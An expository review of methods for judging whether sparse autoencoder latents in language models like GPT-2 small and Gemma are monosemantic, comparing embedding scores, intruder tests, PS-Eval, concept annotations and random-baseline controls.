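The monosemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues proposed for image models in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), is high if the inputs that activate a latent resemble each other. It needs the latent's activation $a_n$ on each input $n$ and a separate embedding model that turns each input into a vector. If $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for inputs $n$ and $m$, the score is the average similarity, weighted by activation:

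$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m}$$

The score can range from −1 to 1, but the typical score for unrelated images depends on the embedding model. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports an average similarity between images of 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. A latent that fired on images at random would therefore score about 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3. A score means little unless the study also reports the average for random pairs.

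A low score can come from two meanings or from one broad meaning. Suppose passages on the same topic have a similarity of 0.8 and passages on different topics have a similarity of 0.1. A latent that fires equally often and equally strongly on two topics scores 0.45. If the second topic accounts for 10% of firings, the score is 0.67. A latent with a single broad meaning, such as legal writing, could easily get the same score.

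Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tried a related measure on text. They take a new passage $q$ and compare it with a set of passages that activate the latent, $E^+$, and a set that do not, $E^-$:

$$\Delta(q)=\operatorname*{mean}_{e\in E^+}\cos(q,e)-\operatorname*{mean}_{e\in E^-}\cos(q,e)$$

The score is the AUC for telling activating passages from non-activating ones by their $\Delta$. The subtraction removes any similarity that all passages share, so 0.5 always means chance. But the embeddings barely reflect which token the latent fired on, so a latent for a single word can look incoherent, as the "Poly" latent could under PRISM. The scores correlated only 0.48 with human performance on the intruder test described below.

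### Agreement among the SAE's own latents

Filus and Pokuciński wanted a measure that does not depend on an embedding model, so they used the SAE itself to judge similarity. They count a latent as active on an image if it exceeds its own average activation in training. Let $B_n$ be the set of latents active on image $n$. For two images that both activate the latent in question, the similarity is the number of active latents they share, divided by the number active on either:

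$$J(B_n,B_m)=\frac{|B_n\cap B_m|}{|B_n\cup B_m|}$$

The latent's score is the average of $J$ over up to 1,000 random pairs of images. If ten latents are active on each image and two images share five of them, $J$ is 5/15, or 0.33. If they share only the latent under test, $J$ is at its minimum of 1/19, or 0.05. With 64 active latents per image, the minimum falls to 0.008, so scores from SAEs with different sparsity are hard to compare.

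A high score means that the latent tends to fire with the same other latents. For example, a latent for bird wings tends to fire with latents for beaks and feathers. This can make the score misleading. A latent that fires on both "plaintiff" and semicolons in court judgments would score well despite responding to two different things, because the other legal latents are active each time. A latent for the word "papers" would score badly, even though it responds to a single word, because the word appears in so many settings.

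The two scores agree well when the embedding model spreads images out evenly. With DINOv3, their correlation across latents was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs, but with CLIP it was as low as 0.22. Even with DINOv3, the scores sometimes disagree. One latent fires on islands and musical instruments, and another on a jumble of animals, textures, boats and food. The coherence score is higher for the first latent (0.12 against 0.05), but the embedding score ranks them in the opposite order.

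Neither score is clearly the better guide to what a latent does. Filus and Pokuciński trained a classifier on each SAE's latents, then removed the four latents most relevant to a class. Across the SAEs for CLIP, the resulting loss of accuracy correlated more strongly with the average coherence score (0.86) than with the embedding score (0.65). For DINOv3 and BLIP2, the correlation was slightly stronger with the embedding score. All of these results concern images, and text may behave differently because a frequent word can occur in almost any context.

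### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose also adapted an odd-one-out test. The judge, a person or a language model, reads five passages of 32 tokens. Four of them activate the latent, and all four come from the same tenth of its activation range. The fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. Marks show where the latent fires, and the intruder has marks on random tokens. The score is the judge's accuracy, averaged over the ten strength ranges:

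$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{d=1}^{10}\frac{\text{intruders found in range } d}{\text{trials in range } d}$$

Guessing gives 20%.

They ran the test on SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a language model about the size of GPT-2 small. Acting as the human judges, they found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 latents, and 78% of the time when the firings were strongest. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with theirs at 0.84. The choice of judge matters, since Llama 3.1 8B scored only 27%.

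A high score shows that people can recognise what the latent responds to, but not that it responds to only one thing. Suppose a latent has two unrelated, equally common meanings, and the judge looks for a passage unlike any of the others. If the four activating passages split two and two, or all share one meaning, only the intruder has no match, so the judge finds it. A three-to-one split, which happens half the time, leaves two passages without a match, and the judge has to guess between them. The expected score is therefore 75%.

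| Meanings of the latent | Expected score with an otherwise perfect judge |
|---|---|
| One | 100% |
| Two, with 90% and 10% of firings | 85% |
| Two, equally common | 75% |
| Three, equally common | 56% |

The latent with two equally common meanings scores above the 65% average that human judges reached on real latents. The one with a 10% second meaning scores in the range that Paulo and Belrose call a very high degree of interpretability. Reading the errors on such a latent would help, because a judge who is wrong will usually have picked a passage with the rarer meaning.

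The test misses a second meaning that appears only at a different strength, because the four passages always come from one range. A variant can catch this by using five passages that all activate the latent, with one from a different range. If the latent has the same meaning at every strength, the judge should do no better than chance at picking that passage out. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a very weak firing among very strong ones 51% of the time. When it had to find a strong firing among weak ones, it did no better than chance, and sometimes only reached about 13%. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents cannot be both monosemantic and simply on or off. The asymmetry could also arise if weak firings were mostly noise, since one noisy passage stands out among four clear ones, but a clear passage doesn't stand out among four that have nothing in common.

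### PS-Eval: one word, two senses

Minegishi and colleagues built PS-Eval, a test for GPT-2 small that uses words with several senses. It has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, used in the same sense in half of the pairs and in different senses in the other half. For each pair, the test checks whether the same latent fires most strongly on the word in both sentences.

The word "space" means a gap in a sentence about teeth and in one about a jungle clearing, but not in one about astronauts.

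| Pair | Same strongest latent | Different strongest latents |
|---|---|---|
| Jungle and teeth (same sense) | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Astronauts and teeth (different senses) | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Suppose latent 12 is strongest for the jungle and the teeth, and latent 31 for the astronauts. The SAE then gets one true positive and one true negative, a perfect result. If latent 12 is strongest in all three sentences, the second pair becomes a false positive. Over the whole set, the main figures are

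$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{TN}{TN+FP},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

High recall means that the same sense usually gets the same latent, and high specificity means that different senses get different ones.

Recall and specificity can each be misleading on their own. If the strongest latent were random, two sentences would share it once in 24,576 times, so specificity would be almost perfect and recall almost zero. Minegishi and colleagues point this out and suggest accuracy or F1 as a single measure. However, F1 can be too generous to an SAE in which one latent is strongest on every input. Such an SAE has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, but its F1 is 0.67. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as for the random SAE, so accuracy is the safer choice.

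In their results, specificity rose from about layer 6 of GPT-2 small onward, which they take as a sign that deeper layers separate word senses. That is plausible, but specificity would also rise if the choice of strongest latent became more erratic, and the SAEs' reconstruction got worse at the same depths. They also found that ReLU SAEs had a higher F1 than TopK SAEs. But their TopK SAEs kept between 96 and 384 latents per token, far more than the 32 in OpenAI's SAE for GPT-2, so the ranking may not hold for SAEs that sparse.

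The comparison uses only the strongest latent, which may have little to do with the sense. An SAE could have one strong latent for the word "space" and a weaker one for each sense. This SAE would fail every different-sense pair even though it separates the senses. Something like this seems to happen with "ball". When the sentence is about a dance, the strongest latent promotes "oons", "istics", "oon" and "antine", which mostly complete longer words such as "balloons" and "ballistics". That latent looks more like the "Poly" one than a latent for formal dances.

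### Matching latents to annotated concepts

If people have already marked which inputs contain which concepts, a researcher can check each latent against the list. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* does this with photographs of birds that carry 312 annotated attributes, and with everyday scenes that contain 80 kinds of object. For attribute $a$ and latent $l$, it compares the images that have the attribute with the images on which the latent fires, and picks the latent with the highest F1:

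$$l_a^{*}=\arg\max_{l}\,F_1(a,l)$$

A high F1 means the latent fires on most images with the attribute and few without it. If several attributes match the same latent, that latent may be polysemantic.

To let several latents represent an attribute together, the method picks the best latent, sets aside the images it covers, and repeats this on the remaining images until F1 stops improving. Suppose four of ten birds have a striped belly. One latent fires on two of them and on no other birds, for an F1 of 0.67. A second fires on the other two and on one plain bird, for an F1 of 0.57. Together they cover all four striped birds and one plain bird, for an F1 of 0.89.

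The count can be too high, because a latent that several attributes share may stand for a part they have in common, as the "yellow" latent showed. It can also be too low, because it misses any second meaning that isn't on the list. And a latent can match a concept that only tends to appear alongside what the latent represents. For example, the best match for "sports ball" in one SAE fires on tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball.

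To catch the last problem, the study edits images so that one attribute changes and everything else stays the same. Its second score is

$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the matched latents fire when the edit adds their concept, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the change when it removes their concept. If the latents switch on in 60% of the additions and off in 50% of the removals, the score is $0.6-(-0.5)=1.1$. A latent that only tracks the surroundings scores about zero. In TopK SAEs for the bird photographs, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, but this score peaked early and then fell sharply, so some of the extra matches were probably coincidences. For text, an annotator can make such pairs by changing a word.

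### Two verdicts on one latent

Imagine a latent that fires on the word "seal" and nothing else. Its three example passages are about a zoo, a leaking pipe and a court document, with activations of 2, 1 and 1. An embedding model gives a similarity of 0.10 for the zoo and the pipe, 0.20 for the zoo and the court, and 0.15 for the pipe and the court. The monosemanticity score is

$$\frac{2(0.10)+2(0.20)+1(0.15)}{2+2+1}=0.15$$

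If random passages in this model have an average similarity of 0.12, the latent looks thoroughly polysemantic. In the intruder test, the judge sees four passages with "seal" marked and one with another word marked, and always picks the intruder, so the latent scores 100%.

Both results are correct, since the passages share no topic but the latent has one trigger. PS-Eval would agree with the embedding score, because it counts an error when the same latent is strongest for a zoo animal and a pipe fitting. The intruder test is more useful to an annotator who wants to know what makes the latent fire, and the embedding score is more useful to one who wants to use the latent to find text about animals.

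### Random models

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) lists real latents of this kind. One fires on "trainers" in passages about a tennis club, medical training equipment and running shoes. Another fires on "Stark" in passages about the city of Starkville, a lighting designer at Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Both come from SAEs trained on transformers with random weights.

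Heap and colleagues took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one version they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. In another they used the models' original weights from before training. They then trained TopK SAEs on every version and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more in the smallest model, which fits the clear difference that Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer model. Scores fell to about chance when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

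That last result suggests an explanation. A random network still turns the same word into similar vectors each time, and most words are rare. An SAE can therefore find a latent for "tasks" or "small" even if the network has computed nothing useful.

Such latents are close to monosemantic as detectors of words, so their high scores are accurate. But as with the shuffled one-layer model, the scores don't show that training put those concepts there. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained transformers than in random ones.

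They also found a measure that does separate the two. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on four different tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose with depth in trained models but stayed low in random ones. High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent has a coherent meaning, because latents that fire on arbitrary tokens also have high entropy. However, only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still fitted their labels well.

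### Random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and randomized part of the SAE instead. In one version, the decoder directions stay fixed at their random starting values. In another, they can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. In a third, the encoder directions stay fixed, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents per token.

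| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy at detecting a concept from one latent | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labels for the SAE with a near-random decoder scored about 0.88 on detection, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong, because it uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across three layers of two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for detecting concepts, and 20 of 30 for editing.

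"Near random" also leaves more room for learning than it seems to. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that point, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. But raising the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only 0.31 with such a concept, barely changed the accuracy at detecting concepts (0.64) and lowered the editing score only to 0.68. So these two measures do seem insensitive to the decoder's directions.

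Of the three versions, the one with a fixed encoder is the most relevant to polysemanticity, because the encoder determines which tokens activate a latent, and the other two can still learn this freely. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of latents had a label score above 0.7. This gap is much larger than the headline figures suggest, and it is evidence that training the encoder makes latents more interpretable. The 30% is still a useful warning, and it is consistent with the patterns annotators saw along random directions in BERT.

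Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known concepts in 100 dimensions. When all the concepts were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three concepts, while a TopK SAE matched 99.9% of them. When some concepts were much rarer than others, the TopK SAE matched 43%, and the other three types of SAE matched 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that individual latents are pure. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

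The embedding score has a similar problem. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. For these two baselines, the average monosemanticity score hardly changed, but the match with annotated concepts dropped clearly and the score on edited images fell almost to zero. Larger untrained dictionaries contain more chance matches, so the study corrects the matching score by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

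### Which control to include

A study of how many of GPT-2's SAE latents are polysemantic should include a control SAE with a fixed random encoder, trained on the same activations. The researchers can mix the control latents with the real ones, matched for how often they fire, without telling the annotators which are which. If the annotators call 30% of the control latents and 80% of the real ones monosemantic, the difference comes from what the real SAE learned. If the figures are 70% and 80%, most of the apparent monosemanticity comes from the text or from the annotators' willingness to see patterns.

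Researchers who also claim that GPT-2 learned these concepts need a second control, an SAE trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Keeping the trained token embeddings makes this test stricter, because any remaining difference must then come from the layers. Researchers should compare latents that fire on many different tokens as a separate group, since single-word latents will probably look equally clean in both SAEs. Neither control takes much compute, given that Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs for the much larger Gemma-2-2B in about 12 hours on one GPU.

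## What this means for GPT-2 and other small models

Small models take little compute to study. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran their main audit of GPT-2 small in about 20 minutes on a laptop. They didn't have to train an SAE or label its latents, because Bloom's SAEs and Neuronpedia's labels were already public. Researchers have also traced in detail how GPT-2 small performs one task, so they can check an SAE against that known mechanism.

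Everyone who uses a shared dictionary inherits its faults. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) reused Bloom's layer-6 SAE and sorted 2,048 latents into families by which tokens appear together near where they fire. If another group studies the same latents and reaches a similar conclusion, the agreement is weak evidence about GPT-2, because a mixed latent would mislead both groups in the same way.

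Ready-made dictionaries now exist for larger models too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses 425,984 public latents from the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. Between 10,700 and 31,100 of them responded differently when the researchers altered a single example. Nobody can check that many labels by hand, so work on larger models depends even more on automatic labels.

### Attention heads judged by their latents

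Each of GPT-2 small's 12 attention blocks contains 12 heads. A head takes information from earlier tokens and outputs 64 numbers for the current one. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted to know what each of the 144 heads does. They trained one SAE per layer on the outputs of all 12 heads joined together, which makes 768 numbers. A latent's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ then splits into 12 slices, one for each head, and head $k$'s share of latent $i$ is

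$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12}\lVert\mathbf{d}_{i,j}\rVert}$$

If every head contributes equally, each share is 8.3%. If one head's slice has length 0.9 and the other 11 slices divide the rest of the direction equally, that head's share is only 38%, although it accounts for 81% of the squared length. The shares are more useful for ranking latents than for measuring how much a head contributes.

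For each head, one of the researchers took the ten latents with the highest shares, read their dashboards and judged whether the latents had anything in common.

| Verdict | Heads | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibly monosemantic: all ten latents related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Plausibly monosemantic, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.5% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.7% |
| Polysemantic | 118 | 81.9% |

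The abstract's figure of "at least 90%" polysemantic heads counts every head below the first row. Kissane and colleagues call it a lower bound because one unrelated latent is enough to show that a head has a second role, but a head could still have one even if all ten of its latents examined are related. The layer-5 dictionary has more than 44,000 latents, so ten is a tiny sample of what a head helps to write.

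It is a lower bound only if the annotator read the latents correctly, because a mistake about a latent leads to a mistake about the head. If three of a head's latents fire on the fragment "Poly" and the annotator labels them "polymers", "Pacific islands" and "colleges", the head seems to have three jobs when it has one. The annotator can just as easily give the label "plural nouns" to several latents that behave differently, so that the head seems to have fewer jobs than it has.

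Random mistakes of this kind can't explain the result, though. The researchers separately checked 30 latents per layer and found about 80% interpretable. If every head had one job and each of its latents had an independent 20% chance of looking unrelated, about 15 heads would have ten related latents, close to the 14 in the table. But about 82 heads would have one or two unrelated latents, and the annotator found only eight such heads.

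Consistently dividing concepts too finely could explain it. All ten latents of head 5.10 (head 10 of layer 5, counting from zero) track the text's topic and promote related words. The annotator called the head polysemantic because some of the topics are unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues accept that it could also count as a monosemantic "context" head. They don't say how many of the other 117 verdicts depend on the same choice.

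The researchers confirmed the conclusion about head 10.2 without using an SAE. The head's SAE latents had suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and continues web addresses after "pic.twitter.com/". The researchers wrote test prompts for both tasks and switched off each head in layer 10 in turn. Switching off 10.2 hurt performance the most on both tasks. This is much stronger evidence than the dashboards provide, but it covers only one head.

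### One neuron and 475 latents

The same kind of calculation can link latents to neurons. One public SAE covers the second MLP block of a two-layer, 33-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories. The SAE has 32,768 latents. For 475 of them, the largest number in the decoder direction corresponds to neuron 703, while for many neurons this is true of only a handful of latents. The 475 include latents for "Once upon a time", for excited sentences that call for an exclamation mark and for verbs ending in "-ing".

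A latent's largest component can be at neuron 703 even if the latent depends little on that neuron. If a unit-length direction has 0.2 at neuron 703 and less at every other neuron, neuron 703 accounts for only 4% of its squared length. Most of the latents examined were spread over many more than ten neurons. Those with the largest activations were easy to label but depended little on neuron 703, and those that pointed most strongly toward it were harder to interpret. The count shows that the SAE uses neuron 703 in many of its directions, not that the neuron has hundreds of meanings. Finding out how many things the neuron responds to would require reading the passages where it fires.

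Even the readable labels call for some caution here, because some of this SAE's top-activating examples still looked interpretable while a bug was feeding it activations from the wrong layer.

### Latents that need their neighbours

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that some latents in GPT-2 small can be understood only alongside the latents that fire with them. For each pair of latents, they divided the number of tokens on which both fire by the number on which either fires, then kept the pairs with the highest ratios. This left small clusters of latents that tend to fire together.

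One cluster in layer 0 has eight latents for the days of the week. Seven each represent one day. The eighth, latent 8838, has a dashboard full of Tuesdays and looks almost the same as the real Tuesday latent. But it also fires on "Friday" without a leading space, about as strongly as the Friday latent does. GPT-2's tokenizer has separate tokens for day names with and without a leading space, and 8838 marks the ones without.

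| Token | Latents active in the cluster |
|---|---|
| " Friday", with a space | Friday |
| "Friday", without a space | Friday and 8838 |

Someone who labelled 8838 "Tuesday" would be wrong about what it contributes, and would probably dismiss its firings on other days as noise. Testing near misses would catch the mistake if the annotator thought to vary the space. The annotator can look at the other active latents for a hint about what to vary. If the Friday latent is already active, a second latent on the same token probably carries some other information.

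Other clusters in layer 0 work the same way. One latent separates "-ise" from "-ize" spellings across many words, and another separates pairs such as "German" and "Germans". In layer 8, five latents together track how far a character is from the start of a social media link, for example in the jumble of letters after ".twitter.com/".

Ambiguous text can also activate several latents at once. Five latents in layer 8 divide up the uses of "how", with one for questions and another for degree, as in "how difficult this issue is". Both are active on "how I train you", which could begin a question or be part of a statement. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model may be representing both readings, but an annotator might see this as a mixed latent firing on the wrong sense.

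Most latents could still be interpreted on their own. Clarke and colleagues ignored activations below 1.5, so they may have missed latents that modify others only weakly.

### When an adjective switches latents off

A label also seems to imply that the latent will fire whenever its concept is present. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this by adding adjectives to nouns. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents that fire on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" should also fire on it in "This is a yellow shovel", perhaps with a few more for "yellow".

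The experiment compared the latents active on each of 200 nouns with and without adjectives, using up to five adjectives per noun. If 50 latents are active on the bare noun and 20 of them are inactive once adjectives are added, the loss is 40%. In Gemma 3 270M, the model used for the main results, the loss was typically between 20% and 60%. It rose with the number of adjectives and tended to be higher in deeper layers.

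Some of this loss may be correct behaviour. In the short sentence, "shovel" comes straight after "a", so a latent for "noun right after an article" should switch off when "yellow" comes between them. This would fit the finding that the first adjective usually causes the largest change. Bolik and colleagues didn't sort the lost latents by meaning, so we don't know what share should have stayed on.

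Absorption could also keep a general latent from activating, but SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed similar trends. Interference is another possible cause. When Bolik and colleagues added random latent directions to GPT-2's activations, many active latents switched off. In the Gemma models, the effect depended much more on the layer and on the sign of the added directions, yet real adjectives caused losses of similar size in GPT-2 and Gemma. They conclude that interference probably contributes but isn't the main cause.

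GPT-2 small needs separate treatment because the experiment used OpenAI's TopK SAEs for it. If an SAE always keeps 32 latents active on each token, a new latent for "yellow" can become active only if another turns off. Some of GPT-2's lost latents therefore result from the SAE's design.

An annotator can allow for this by testing a label on the bare word and on longer phrases. A researcher who looks at only one layer might also take an inactive latent to mean that the model has no information about a concept, even though the model represented that concept a few layers earlier. In Gemma 3 270M, up to about 60% of the lost latents in the middle layers had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself.

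### Completing a sentence with the right name

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and others traced how GPT-2 small does this. Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others pass this information to the end of the sentence, and a third group copies the name that appears only once. Because the steps are known, researchers can check whether an SAE has latents for the information these steps use.

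Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a dictionary from the known answers and compared SAEs with it. Their supervised dictionary describes the activation $\mathbf{a}$ at a given head as an average plus three vectors, one for the name that appears once (IO), one for the repeated name (S) and one for which of them comes first (Pos):

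$$\mathbf{a}\approx\bar{\mathbf{a}}+\mathbf{u}_{\text{IO}}+\mathbf{u}_{\text{S}}+\mathbf{u}_{\text{Pos}}$$

The vector for "IO is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where the IO is Mary, minus the overall average. Suppose one of the head's numbers averages 2 overall, 5 when the IO is Mary and 1 when it is Anna. Mary's vector then has 3 in that position and Anna's has −1. To make GPT-2 treat a Mary sentence as an Anna sentence, the researchers subtract Mary's vector and add Anna's, which lowers the number by 4.

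They then tried to do the same with SAE latents, removing one and adding another. The edit should be small, because otherwise an SAE could pass the test without representing the names and their order separately. An SAE with a latent for every combination of two names and an order could reconstruct the activation for any IOI sentence from one latent, but swapping that latent would replace all three pieces of information at once. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed.

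The results depended heavily on the SAE's type and training data. Standard SAEs trained only on IOI sentences rebuilt the activations well enough for GPT-2 to do the task, but were much worse than the supervised dictionary for editing. Standard SAEs trained on OpenWebText were poor at both. Gated and TopK SAEs trained on IOI sentences came close to the supervised dictionary in editing.

Edits worked best when the researchers picked the latents that brought the activation closest to its target. Picking latents by how well they matched a name worked less well. Many latents had clear meanings, with F1 scores above 0.8, including some in the OpenWebText SAEs. But a good label doesn't guarantee a good edit, evidently because a latent can match "the answer is Mary" quite well without carrying all the information GPT-2 uses about Mary.

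Bloom's SAEs have the standard design and were trained on OpenWebText, like the weakest group here. But they are applied to the residual stream rather than to individual heads, so they could do better or worse.

Latents can still suggest what to test. Wang and others had found that GPT-2 uses a signal about the position of the repeated name, but they hadn't worked out what the signal was. Kissane and colleagues switched off the latents in their layer-5 SAE one at a time and found three that mattered. All three fire on a repeated word, but they differ in whether the word first appeared before or after "and".

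They checked this idea without the SAE, by replacing the outputs of the attention blocks in layers 5 and 6 with outputs from altered sentences. Changing both names and adding filler text in two places, while keeping the repeated name on the same side of "and", preserved 93% of GPT-2's preference for the right name. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. The position signal depends on "and", but the amount preserved also varied with the replacement word, from 68% for "plus" to 29% for "including".

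They could not follow the whole circuit this way because their SAEs for layer 0 and layers 7 to 11 lost too much information. They suspect that the later layers need a separate latent for each name, and that each would activate too rarely for the SAE to learn it.

### What the "keys" latent could not explain

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested GPT-2 on 300 IOI sentences, of which it completed 239 correctly. They then looked for latents in Bloom's layer-8 SAE that were more active on the failures. The strongest was latent 17,491, the one labelled as cryptographic keys, which was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys" and on only 19 of the other 255.

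The label suggests a neat explanation, in which GPT-2 mistakes door keys for encryption keys and loses track of the names. Three checks undermined it:

- Removing the latent's contribution from the "keys" sentences didn't help. GPT-2 got two of the 45 right instead of three.
- The original 768 activations predicted failure as well as the 100 most relevant latents did, with AUCs of 0.929 and 0.927.
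- With five different random sets of sentences, GPT-2 always failed on 75–93% of the "keys" sentences, but latent 17,491 was the strongest predictor in only one set.

The label adds little, because the latent was a good detector of the word "keys", which happened to go with failure. The latent was active on 42 failures and three successes, the same split as the "keys" sentences. Its AUC was 0.839, and a rule that looked for "keys" in the prompt would have an AUC of 0.838.

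The failure may come from how the audit scored answers rather than from confused meanings. The audit counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, but after "gave the keys to", GPT-2 could easily continue with "the", as in "the keys to the car". Makelov and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only the probabilities of the two names.

So the latent helped reveal that GPT-2 has trouble with sentences about keys, but not why. A simple count of failures by object would also have revealed the problem. Without the "keys" sentences, the number of latents significantly related to failure fell from 146 to five, so most of the audit's findings concerned that one word.

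### Model, dictionary or label

A narrower residual stream causes more interference if the number of active concepts stays the same. With 32 active concepts, the typical interference is 0.204 in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions and 0.118 in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304. But larger models may also use more concepts at once, so GPT-2's size may not explain these problems. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used SAEs for Gemma with about 100 active latents per token. With 100 active concepts, Gemma's typical interference is 0.208, almost the same as GPT-2's with 32.

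Bolik and colleagues made a more direct comparison that doesn't use labels. They grouped words such as "hawk" and "penguin" by how many active latents they share, then compared the groups with human categories such as "bird". A score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The table gives the score for each model's best layer, using the best SAE where there were several.

| Model | Grouping by the model's activations | Grouping by shared latents |
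|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124M) | 0.304 | 0.218 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.463 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.466 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.444 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.311 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.297 |

GPT-2 small does worst, but size is probably not the main reason. Gemma 3 27B has 100 times as many parameters as Gemma 3 270M but scores no higher. Llama 3.1 8B loses more than GPT-2 does when latents replace activations. These models differ in training data and tokenizer, and their SAEs differ in design, any of which could matter more than size.

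Other evidence points to the dictionary rather than the model. Clarke and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 to 49,152 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 small, and the clusters became smaller as the dictionary grew. Makelov and colleagues also kept the model fixed and found that the SAE's training text determined whether it was useful. The "Tuesday" and "cryptographic keys" labels were annotation mistakes that a larger model would not have prevented.

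Small size could still matter because GPT-2 may not separate two concepts that a larger model would, just as Cammarata's smaller image networks had one broad neuron for cars. A latent that mixes the two would then describe GPT-2 accurately, which an annotator would find hard to see. One way to check is to train a simple classifier on the 768 activations. If it can distinguish door keys from encryption keys when the "keys" latent can't, GPT-2 has the distinction and that latent lacks it, although other latents may carry it. If the classifier fails too, GPT-2 may not make the distinction at that layer.

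Not all of these findings have a counterpart in a larger model.

| Finding | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Most attention heads have several jobs | GPT-2 small |
| Some latents make sense only in clusters | GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B |
| Adjectives switch latents off | GPT-2 small, Gemma 3 (270M to 27B), Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| General-purpose SAEs are poor at editing names | GPT-2 small |
| The "keys" latent predicts failure without causing it | GPT-2 small |
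| One neuron leads the directions of 475 latents | TinyStories model (33M) |

In the Gemma-2-2B cluster for quantities, one latent responds to "some of" and another to "all of", and their relative strengths distinguish "many of" from "almost all of". Clusters also became smaller in wider SAEs for this model, which supports the view that dictionary size matters more here than model size.

This evidence doesn't show whether labels are better or worse in small models. Kissane and colleagues found 80% of latents interpretable in GPT-2 small and 66% in one layer of Gemma-2B. But the Gemma figure is based on only 30 latents, so its margin of error is about 17 points either way. The Gemma SAE also had 90 latents active on an average token, compared with at most 21 for GPT-2. PRISM's labels for GPT-2 small's latents scored close to chance, but its test may not have suited latents that rarely fire.

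The Gemma 3 family would allow a fairer test. Its five sizes have public SAEs with the same design, the same two dictionary sizes and similar sparsity targets, so one annotator could label a random sample of latents from each model without knowing which model they came from. A dictionary of 16,000 latents would still have 26 per dimension of the smallest model and far fewer per dimension of the largest. Using the larger dictionaries for the larger models would bring those ratios closer together, but dictionary size would then differ between models too.
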